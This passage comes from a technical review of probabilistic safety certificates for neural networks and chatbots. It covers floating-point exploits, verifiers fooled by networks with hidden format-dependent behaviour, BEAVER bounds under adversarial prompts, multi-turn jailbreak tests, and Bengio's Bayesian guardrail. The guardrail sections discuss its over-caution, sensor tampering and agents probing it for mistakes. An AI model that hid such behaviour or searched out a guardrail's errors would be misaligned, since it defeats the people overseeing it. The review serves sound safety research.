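The gap closes slowly. Running for an hour instead of a minute narrowed it by a factor of only 2.6 for two of the networks and 7.4 for the third. The rough rule for five inputs predicts 2.8. To certify a failure probability of one in a million, the program would have to reduce the total probability of the undecided cells to about that level. This could be quick if the network is safe by a wide margin on nearly all inputs, but infeasible if a lot of probability lies near the boundary.

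The number of inputs limited the method more than the size of the network did. Boetius and colleagues trained small networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then checked whether the predictions treated men and women similarly enough. The program took less than half an hour with up to seven inputs but more than an hour with eight. With four inputs, enlarging the network to as many as 10,000 neurons had little effect on the running time, perhaps because the larger networks' decision boundaries were no more complicated.

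The method also needs a formula for the probability of each cell. Such formulas exist for independent inputs and for many Bayesian networks, but nobody has one for the photographs a camera will take or the questions users will ask a chatbot. If an analyst substitutes a simpler distribution, the certificate applies only to that distribution.

### Choosing better splits

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to decide where to split the input space. It looks for inputs close to the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and splits the space so that large cells fall entirely on one side. CROWN still checks every cell, so unlucky samples loosen the bounds but can't make them wrong.

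On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, Li and colleagues' program took between 47 seconds and 6.4 minutes on a graphics processor. The upper bounds on the failure probability ranged from 1.5% to 8.7%, and the gaps from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. A basic branch-and-bound program had not finished after two hours. On a controller for landing a rocket, which has nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues' program stopped splitting cells once their probability was below one in a thousand, and many small undecided cells can add up to a wide gap. They acknowledge that the computation needed still grows steeply with the number of inputs in the worst case.

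Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split the inputs by whether they make a chosen neuron's weighted sum negative, rather than dividing the input space directly. Within each group, that neuron's ReLU is linear, and the whole network is linear once the algorithm has fixed the sign of every neuron. The algorithm must terminate because the network has finitely many neurons, but the number of groups can double with each split.

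This allowed them to handle images with 3,072 inputs. They added a little random noise to an image and asked whether the network would still classify it correctly at least 95% of the time. For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, their method settled every test case within two minutes, while Boetius and colleagues' method settled 43%. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, the older method settled 92% of cases and the new one 48%.

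The groups have irregular shapes, so calculating their probabilities exactly is slow when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimate these probabilities by sampling, with a confidence level above 99.99% in nearly all cases. Their soundness proof assumes exact probabilities, so in practice the certificate is statistical. Testing the network on 180 noisy copies of the image and finding no mistakes would answer their question with the same level of confidence.

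### Rounding in the deployed network

All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. In a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, but it equals 1 if the computer subtracts first.

Rounding can affect the verifier's own calculations. Boetius and colleagues mention that their program doesn't account for rounding errors when it adds up cell probabilities. In a 32-bit format, 1 minus one in a billion rounds to exactly 1, so a program that subtracts the safe cells' total from 1 could report a failure probability of zero. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, as in verified interval iteration, would fix this.

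Even if a verifier uses exact arithmetic, its proof can still fail in practice when the network itself runs with rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. A verifier had proved that no small change to certain images would alter a network's answer. They searched among images where the proof held by a tiny margin and found small changes that did alter the answer. Different implementations of the same network made different rounding errors, so each had its own counterexamples. Jia and Rinard also designed networks for which CROWN gave wrong results.

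Rounding usually has little effect on a probability bound for an ordinarily trained network, but it can matter when the bound is also small. Suppose rounding can change a network's output by up to 10⁻⁶, and one input in a million gives a safe output within 10⁻⁶ of the failure threshold. If rounding makes all of these inputs fail, it adds one in a million to the failure probability. That hardly affects a bound of 1%, but it would make a claimed bound of one in a billion about a thousand times too low.

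Someone who controls the weights can cause a much larger error. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built image classifiers with hidden behavior that depends on the number format or on the order in which the computer adds numbers. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when the processor handled them one at a time. Because the weights were the same in both cases, a risk bound derived from the network's real-number description would also be the same.

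They tested eight verifiers, and each missed the hidden behavior in at least two of the networks. Some of these verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the network's exact output, not the output that a particular computer will produce. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed output if it uses the same number format and order of operations as the deployed network. On many systems the order varies from run to run, so checking only one order can miss a possible output.

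### Allowing for rounding

Jia and Rinard suggested either modeling rounding in both the verifier and the network, or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) takes the first approach for a simple kind of certificate. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L · ε, changing the input by ε or less cannot change the answer.

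L is usually an overestimate, which leaves some room for rounding, but not always enough. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations exactly. For three networks trained in the ordinary way, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual values of ε, but false certificates did exist for much smaller changes, of about two in a million or less.

Murray then altered the networks so that they added and later subtracted very large numbers. With exact arithmetic the large numbers nearly cancel, but in floating point they leave rounding errors. The altered network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and the search showed that at least 24 of the certificates were false. For a network that classifies color photographs,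 at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

The repaired check requires the lead to exceed L · ε by a margin that covers the largest rounding error the network could make on any input within ε of the original. The certifier must also prove that no number becomes too large for the number format. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant. The new certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejects all the certificates that the search had shown to be false. It loses few valid certificates on most of the networks. The loss is larger for color photographs, but measuring the network's behavior at higher precision before deployment recovers most of it. The program that performs the check is separate from the formal proof and has not been verified.

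A similar margin would work for branch and bound. The verifier would count a cell as safe only if every output clears the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error. Cells that clear it by less would remain undecided and still count toward the upper bound. The programs of Boetius et al. and Li et al. have no such margin. They settle a cell as soon as the computed range lies on one side of the threshold.

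## Certificates computed for language models

The probabilities of a chatbot's answers are easier to find than those of the questions it will receive. For a fixed prompt, a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the chatbot normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any particular answer. Some researchers use such calculations to bound the probability that one prompt leads to a harmful answer. Others use random sampling to bound the risk over many prompts or whole conversations.

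### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each branch adds one token, and a path ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the model produces "I" first with probability 0.6 and "can't" next with probability 0.5, the answers that begin "I can't" have a total probability of 0.3.

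Suppose a program explores part of this tree and applies a harm detector to the finished answers it finds. Let H be the total probability of the harmful answers, S that of the safe ones, and U the probability it has not yet explored. The probability p of a harmful answer then satisfies

H ≤ p ≤ H + U = 1 − S.

If the program has found harmful answers with total probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ and safe answers with total probability 0.93, about 0.07 of the probability is unexplored, and p is between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.07. So for this prompt, model, sampling settings and length limit, the detector would flag at most 7% of answers. This bound needs no confidence level, because the program didn't rely on random samples.

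Finding more harmful answers would raise the lower bound but leave the upper bound at 0.07. Only confirming more safe answers can lower the upper bound, and reducing it to one in a million requires safe answers with a total probability of 0.999999. If a partial answer already breaks a rule and no continuation can repair it, the program can take a shortcut and count the whole branch as harmful. This shortcut helps only the lower bound, because an answer with a harmless beginning may still turn out to be harmful.

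When answers are long, most of the probability goes unchecked. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely wordings once every five tokens, and those choices determine the rest of the text. A 100-token answer involves 20 such choices, so there are about a million possible answers, each with a probability of about one in a million. Confirming 93% of the probability means checking about 975,000 answers. A 1,000-token answer involves 200 choices, which gives about 10⁶⁰ possible answers. Even if every one is harmless, checking a billion of them still leaves an upper bound of almost exactly 1 on the probability of a harmful answer.

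### BEAVER

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that explores this tree in order of probability:

1. Choose the most probable answer, finished or partial, that is still unresolved.
2. If it is finished, apply the rule and add its probability to the safe or the violating total.
3. If it is partial, run the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and add each extended answer to the unresolved list.
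4. Repeat until every unresolved answer has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or until the budget of model runs is used up.

The bounds are valid whenever the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that explores the tree one model run at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs, whatever order it searches in.

Many small unresolved answers can add up to a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds, as undecided cells can in branch and bound. In a toy example in the paper, a model replies to a request with a computer command, and the rule forbids certain dangerous commands. With a tolerance of 0.08, the program stops after eight model runs and bounds the probability of a violation between 0.09 and 0.42.

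The rule can be any deterministic check that depends only on the complete answer, such as a word search, a code analyzer, a trained classifier, or a language model that always gives the same result for the same answer. The certificate covers violations of this rule, which may differ from real harm.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, each with its own rule. The rules forbade revealing any of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked files of the company Enron, writing insecure code, and producing text that a classifier scored as toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, all of which included instructions that pressed the model to break the rule. Answers were limited to 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the other two. The paper bounds the probability of obeying each rule, and the table converts those figures into average bounds on the probability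 of breaking it.

| Model | Reveals an email address | Writes toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% to 48.7% | 9.2% to 31.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4% to 47.3% | 68.3% to 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7% to 53.0% | 60.6% to 99.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4% to 53.4% | 21.4% to 43.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7% to 49.0% | 76.3% to 97.8% |

The email bounds are tight because an address is short and the model usually has only a few likely candidates. The program needed 15 to 26 model runs per prompt on average. A sentence can continue in many more ways, so the toxicity bounds are 21 to 39 percentage points apart even after about 450 to 600 runs.

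Refusals are also hard to certify. Some models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and these chains are far too long to explore as a tree. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains at random and explored only the answers that could follow each one. In the toxicity task, 301 of the chains sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended with a decision to refuse. The program could certify the answer as safe for only one of these chains, even though a violation probability of up to 10% counted as safe. A refusal can be worded in so many ways that most of the probability remained unexplored.

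Extra computation reduces the unexplored probability slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the insecure-code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average unexplored probability from 39% to 15%, but raised the average number of model runs from 219 to 6,126. If that trend continued, reducing it to one in a million would take around 10²² runs per prompt. By comparison, sampling three million 32-token answers takes about 96 million runs and, if none of them broke the rule, would certify a bound of one in a million with 95% confidence.

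BEAVER gives much tighter bounds if the chatbot never samples unlikely tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues tested sampling only from the most likely tokens, with extra weight on the top ones. For Qwen3-4B, the average unexplored probability fell to 1.1% for code and 3.6% for toxicity. If the chatbot always picks the single most likely token, each prompt has only one answer, and nothing remains unexplored. These settings remove rare answers, so the tighter bounds are valid for a company that deploys the model this way. The bounds don't apply if someone downloads the model and chooses other settings, and they don't reduce the uncertainty about which prompts people will type.

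Rounding affects these certificates too. The soundness proof assumes that the model's calculated probabilities are exact, but the reported probabilities varied slightly between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the test, three to six of the 300 prompts changed category.

### Guided search for harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues also explore the tree, but direct the search toward harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a lower bound on p, valid however well the search works. For an upper bound, they use only the Clopper–Pearson interval computed from ordinary random answers.

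The experiments tested Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B on a few requests for dangerous or illegal help, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer. In most tests, the detector looked for words on a short blacklist. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens in total. The table shows the results for two requests about explosives, with each model sampling from its ten most likely tokens at the standard temperature of 1.

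| Model | Lower bound (certain) | Upper bound (from a 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

For Phi-4, the upper bound is over ten trillion times the lower bound, so the true probability could be negligible or as high as one in four. Across all published settings, the smallest positive lower bound was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴, and the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%.

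The upper bounds are high because the samples were small. None of the random answers contained a blacklisted word, so the Clopper–Pearson formula gives the number of answers behind each bound. The 26.4% bound corresponds to about 12 answers, and the 3.8% bound to about 95 much shorter ones.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with similar budgets. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, BEAVER proved that 47 of the 50 prompts had a violation probability above 10%, while the guided search proved this for 20. But violations were common on those prompts, and Nazeri and colleagues aim to find very rare ones.

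### Distributions of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues also made claims about many prompts at once by sampling randomly from distributions that combine a set of requests with many adversarial instructions. For example, they drew their 300 toxicity prompts from 5,000 such combinations.

A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that its violation probability is above 10%. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 54 of the 300 prompts were risky, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 13.8% to 22.8%. This supports the statement that, with 95% confidence, at least 13.8% of the prompts in this distribution lead to toxic text more than 10% of the time.

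A sound upper bound on the share of such prompts is about 58%, because it has to include all 158 prompts that BEAVER did not prove safe. The 22.8% figure is lower because it counts the 104 prompts that BEAVER left undecided as not risky. As Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, that figure bounds only the share that their program would label risky.

The same data give an upper bound on the probability that a random prompt from the distribution produces toxic text. The average of the 300 individual upper bounds is 31.6%. Because the prompts are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 7.1 percentage points, so the probability is at most 38.7% with 95% confidence.

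Testers often leave the details of the distribution implicit in their scripts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for stating the distribution explicitly. The tester starts with a graph whose points might be medical facts, features of a street scene or questions to a chatbot. A Lumos program selects points at random, turns them into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model and asks a judge whether the response is acceptable. It repeats this as many times as the tester specifies and passes the results to Clopper–Pearson or another statistical method.

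Chaudhary and colleagues require that outside tools keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test, so that the repetitions are independent and identically distributed. If the judge is a language model, it has to start a new session for each run. A company that updates its judge halfway through the test would break the second condition.

Both main results are lower bounds on the probability of failure. Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave incorrect and unsafe driving advice with probability at least 90% in scenes with a right turn in the rain. A Lumos program that used BEAVER showed, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts tested.

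### Conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify whole conversations. They started with 68 harmful goals, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and similar dangers and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less obviously harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100 of them. A graph connects two questions if their similarity score is between 0.4 and 0.8, which means they are related but not near-duplicates.

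In the first distribution, a simulated user asks five questions by following a random path through this graph. The second also requires the last question to be close to the harmful goal. In the third, the next question on the path depends on whether the model refused the previous one. In the fourth, the user's questions don't follow the graph's connections and sometimes include a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training.

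Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each combination of goal and distribution, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had given a catastrophic response. They computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for each combination. The table shows the median lower and upper bounds for ordinary random paths.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
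| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 12.3% to 37.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% to 29.1% | 22.9% to 50.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.6% to 35.9% | 26.4% to 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1% to 49.8% | 47.2% to 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 31.8% to 60.7% | 40.3% to 69.1% |

An interval for a single goal supports a statement such as "if this simulated user pursues this goal for five questions, GPT-4o will judge a response catastrophic with probability between 0.1% and 10.6%, at 95% confidence". A median is not a bound for every goal, because up to half the goals may have higher values.

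The lowest median upper bound in these two categories was 7.1%, for Nova Premier on cybercrime under two of the other distributions. The formula gives this value when none of 50 conversations ends in a catastrophic response, so even a perfectly safe model could not have received a lower bound. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because adding more conversations narrowed the intervals only slightly in their trial. That is reasonable for a model that fails often, but doubling the number of conversations roughly halves the upper bound for a model that never fails.

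Each model also has 272 intervals, one for every combination of goal and distribution. A Bonferroni correction would raise the upper bound for 50 conversations without a failure from 7.1% to 17%.

Testing questions in isolation can miss much of this risk. In 157 of the 160 cybercrime tests of DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the share of harmful answers to isolated questions. Models sometimes refused a question on its own but answered it after a few related questions. In a separate experiment on one goal, longer conversations generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude, so a bound certified for five-question conversations may be too low for nine-question ones.

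A tester could instead combine separate bounds for each turn. *TRACE* (2026) adds them up. If each turn has a 7% chance of harm, averaged over the conversations that reach it, the chance of harm in five turns is at most 35%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that each turn's bound holds after every possible conversation history. If each turn is then safe with probability at least 0.93, all five are safe with probability at least 0.93⁵, so the chance of harm is at most about 30%. After ten turns it is at most 52%. The paper tries to tighten these bounds by grouping similar stages of a conversation and bounding the risk of moving from one group to another.

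Both approaches need a model of the user, because what a person types next depends on the previous answer. Angell and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to extending their importance-sampling estimates beyond single questions. Wang and colleagues simulate a user who can choose only from 100 prepared questions, whereas a real attacker can read an answer and write a new question to exploit it.

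### The gap to heavy use

Excluding chatbots that always choose the most likely token, the smallest upper bound in these published results is 3.8%, which Nazeri and colleagues obtained for one request to Llama 3.2 3B. BEAVER probably reached lower values for some individual email prompts, but Wadhwa and colleagues report averages.

A chatbot with a million queries a day would need a harmful-answer probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per query to have a 99% chance of a year without harmful answers. The 3.8% bound is about 1.4 billion times that. Even if society accepted an average of one harmful answer a day, the bound would be 38,000 times too high.

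This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose requests that were likely to cause harm, while most real queries are harmless. Suppose at most one query in 10,000 is dangerous, the 3.8% bound holds for all of those, and a separate argument shows that the other queries never lead to harm. The bound per query would then be 3.8 in a million, which is still about 140,000 times too high for the yearly target.

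More computation would help up to a point. Sampling three million answers as short as Llama's shortest would take about 32 million tokens, so a bound of one in a million for a single prompt is feasible if none of the answers is a failure. A bound of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ would take about 107 billion sampled answers without a failure, and a tree search would have to confirm that answers holding all but 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total probability are safe.

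## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

Certificates for language models cover what a model writes. The harm from an action, such as opening a valve in a chemical plant, also depends on uncertain facts about the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a program that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail weighs many theories of the world and refuses the action if a plausible, cautious theory predicts too much harm. The proposal is part of the Guaranteed Safe AI research program.

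Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote is unsafe, because the member who is right may be in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts can't be below the true probability. The mathematical version also accounts for how plausible each theory is.

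### Why the average over theories is not a bound

A theory here is a full probabilistic description of the world that assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm after any action. The analyst gives each theory a prior weight. When data arrive, she multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory assigned to those data, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

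Suppose an AI system proposes to open a valve, and three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ |
| The valve is worn | 0.0999 | 10⁻⁴ |
| The pipe labels are swapped | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. This is the usual Bayesian prediction, but it isn't an upper bound on the true probability. If the labels are swapped, the true probability is 0.5, about 8,000 times the average.

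### Independent data

Suppose the observations come independently from one fixed distribution, the true theory has a positive prior weight, and no two theories make identical predictions. Then the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, so after some number N of observations, it outweighs every other theory from then on.

The guardrail looks for the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Let w and h be the weight and harm probability of that theory, and let w* and h* be those of the true theory. After N observations w* is at least w, so

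w* · h ≥ w · h ≥ w* · h*.

Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the chosen theory's probability of harm is an upper bound on the true one (Proposition 3.3 of the paper). In the valve example, the products are 9 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. The swapped-labels theory has the largest product, so the bound is 0.5.

The guarantee holds only in the limit. The proposition doesn't give a value for N, and an analyst can't tell whether she has passed it. If the labels are swapped but this makes an explosion only 1% likely, the guardrail would choose the worn-valve theory and report 10⁻⁴, a hundredth of the true probability.

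Telling the theories apart can also take many runs. Suppose two theories differ only in the probability they assign to a catastrophe, one in a million per run versus one in a billion. Each run without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favor of the safer theory by about 1.000001. Multiplying the odds by 20 takes three million such runs, the same number that ordinary testing needs to establish a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence. The Bayesian approach needs less data only if the theories also make different predictions about something easier to observe. For example, a flow meter might reveal swapped labels without anyone opening the valve.

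### A guarantee at every step

An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove bounds that hold at all steps simultaneously, starting from the first, with probability at least 1 − δ. By Proposition 4.2, with at least this probability, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ · P(i*), where P(i*) is its prior weight.

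The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. Let wⱼ be the current weight of theory j, let Pⱼ(z) be the probability it gives to the next observation z, and let m(z) = Σ wⱼ Pⱼ(z) be the weighted average of these probabilities. After the agent observes z, Bayes' rule changes W from 1/w* to m(z)/(w* · P*(z)), where P* is the true theory's probability. Since z really does occur with probability P*(z), the expected new value is

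Σ P*(z) · m(z)/(w* · P*(z)) = (1/w*) · Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w*,

summed over the observations that the true theory allows. The last step holds because m is itself a probability distribution, so its values add up to at most 1.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and a rival theory with equal weight predicts heads every time. W starts at 2. Heads raises it to 3 and tails lowers it to 1, so the average is still 2.

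A process like W, whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, is called a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, which also limited the winnings of the tester who bet on clean runs, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The proposition follows because W starts at 1/P(i*). Bengio and colleagues also construct a case in which, with probability δ, the true theory's weight falls almost exactly to the proposition's limit and never recovers, so the result can't be much improved in general.

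Proposition 4.3 turns this into a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

h* ≤ max (wᵢ · hᵢ) / (δ · P(i*)),

where the maximum is over all theories i. The divisor is often tiny. In the valve example the largest product is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so with δ = 0.05 and P(i*) = 0.01 the bound is 0.1. With P(i*) = 0.001 it is 1, which is vacuous.

### The set of plausible theories

A better bound considers only plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight, from heaviest to lightest, and chooses a number α between 0 and 1. The theory ranked n is in the plausible set if

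wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The sum never exceeds 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α < δ · P(i*), Proposition 4.2 implies that the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4). The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm (Proposition 4.5).

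For the valve, the bound depends on α as follows.

| α | Theories in the set | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.0001 | all three | 0.5 |
| above 0.0001, up to about 0.0999 | sound valve, worn valve | 10⁻⁴ |
| above about 0.0999 | sound valve | 10⁻⁶ |

To choose α, the analyst needs to know P(i*), the prior weight of the true theory, but she doesn't know which theory is true. At δ = 0.05, if P(i*) is 0.01, she can set α to 0.0004 and report a bound of 10⁻⁴. If P(i*) is 0.001, α has to be below 0.00005 and the bound is 0.5. She avoids this problem if she can justify a minimum prior weight for every theory that might be true. With 1,000 theories of equal prior weight, for example, P(i*) is 0.001 whichever one is true.

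The error rate δ also adds to the total risk. If the guardrail approves n actions, each with a bound of at most C, the chance of any harm is at most δ + n · C. To certify a total below one in a million, δ must be below one in a million, and so must α, since P(i*) can't exceed 1. The swapped-labels theory would then be in the set regardless of the true theory's prior weight, so the guardrail would refuse to open the valve.

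### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions, each with ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn a point. The reward for an action is its number of points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows the features but has to infer the list from its rewards. Because there are only 1,024 possible lists, it can calculate their posterior weights exactly. It prefers actions with high expected rewards but sometimes tries others.

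If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, an explosion ends the episode. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps, or until the guardrail rejects every action. The threshold is the expected reward of the best action, averaged over many games, so the best action has roughly a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Bengio and colleagues intend this to resemble situations where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

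Each guardrail rejects an action if its estimate of the probability of harm exceeds a limit C. The table summarizes the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Estimate of harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (known only to the experimenters) | near zero for small C, high for C = 0.1 | generally higher than with the weighted average |
| Weighted average | zero for small C, frequent for larger C | generally lower than with the true theory |
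| Plausible set, α near 0 | few | low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | frequent | higher, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Largest product (Proposition 3.3) | few, as with α near 0 | low, as with α near 0 |

An agent that knows the probabilities exactly can still die if C is too high. If it takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, it dies with probability 0.93.

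All 1,024 theories have the same prior weight, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and an α of 0.001 or more gives no guarantee. In a separate test with random actions and no guardrail, the estimates at larger α were still at or above the true probability much more often than guaranteed. But these successes came mostly from the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore perform well overall and still fail to stop the most dangerous actions.

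The game was favorable to the method because the true theory was always among those considered and the agent didn't have to approximate the posterior.

### If the true theory is missing

The bounds can fail without realizability, the assumption that the true theory has positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose a coin is fair, but only two theories have any prior weight, one predicting heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each flip multiplies the odds between the two theories by 9 or 1/9. As the flips continue, nearly all the posterior weight will shift back and forth between the two theories forever.

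They reply that the result can be adapted for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the available theories closest to it, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the closest theory may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose each observation consists of a fair coin flip and a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident. One theory is right about the coin but gives accidents a probability of one in a billion. The other is right about accidents but predicts heads 60% of the time. The first theory's divergence from the truth is 0.013 and the second's is 0.020, so the posterior eventually favors the first, which understates the probability of an accident by a factor of a million.

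A broader set of theories makes realizability more plausible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows theories of any length written in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. The prior strongly favors theories with short descriptions.

The drawback is a much smaller P(i*). If the prior weight halves with each extra bit and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, P(i*) is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A 95% guarantee from Proposition 4.5 then requires α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, which leaves almost every theory in the plausible set. Suppose two theories split nearly all the posterior weight equally. They differ only in that one assigns each run a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Excluding that theory would take about 700 million runs without a catastrophe, compared with the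 three million that ordinary testing needs.

### Over-caution

Data can never exclude some dangerous theories. For example, a new theory might match a well-confirmed one except that it predicts an explosion if this valve is opened tomorrow. Both theories predict everything observed so far equally well, so the new theory's weight relative to the original never changes. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the new theory has about a millionth of the original's weight, and a guardrail with α below that will block opening the valve. Similar theories exist for every other action, including harmless ones.

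Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as the first of six open problems in the 2024 paper. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior to the agent, but they give no upper bound on how many harmless actions the guardrail would block.

Keeping unlikely theories in the set can help the guardrail prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur, and another predicts when the sensors will record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, and a small enough α is very likely to keep both in the set. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

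### Errors in the posterior

Outside toy problems, a guardrail would have to approximate the posterior. If its approximation omits the swapped-labels theory, the weighted average falls from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁵, and the bound for a small α falls from 0.5 to 10⁻⁴. The user would see no sign of the omission in the output. Variational methods tend to drop improbable but dangerous theories like this one.

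In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio sees reason for optimism because more computing power can improve estimates of the posterior even when data is limited. If so, guardrails could get better as AI systems become more powerful. This claim, too, is about the limit of increasing computing power.

If someone can prove that the omitted theories have a total weight of at most η, then adding η to the average over the remaining theories gives an upper bound on the full average, because no theory can give harm a probability above 1. With η = 0.0001, the valve's average is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. But the proof requires an upper bound on the total unscaled weight of the omitted theories, and variational methods struggle to bound such sums from above. Adding η also doesn't fix the bound from the plausible set, since one omitted theory might give harm a probability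 of 1.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior quickly, perhaps combined with sampling methods. They also propose sampling to find cautious theories, and working with partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Identifying the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. If α is 0.0001, the set can contain up to 10,000 theories, and missing one could invalidate the bound.

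They also ask how to correct for a network's errors when the agent may have learned to exploit them. Suppose the guardrail has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly approving each variation of a dangerous plan. An agent that proposes 5,000 variations has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one approved. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection against an agent that searches for mistakes.

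### Scientist AI

The 2026 paper addresses a related worry, that the network estimating the risk might work toward a harmful goal. Its proposed design, called Scientist AI, centers on the Predictor, a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data separate "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to estimate whether claims are true instead of imitating the people who make them. A guardrail withholds a prediction if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

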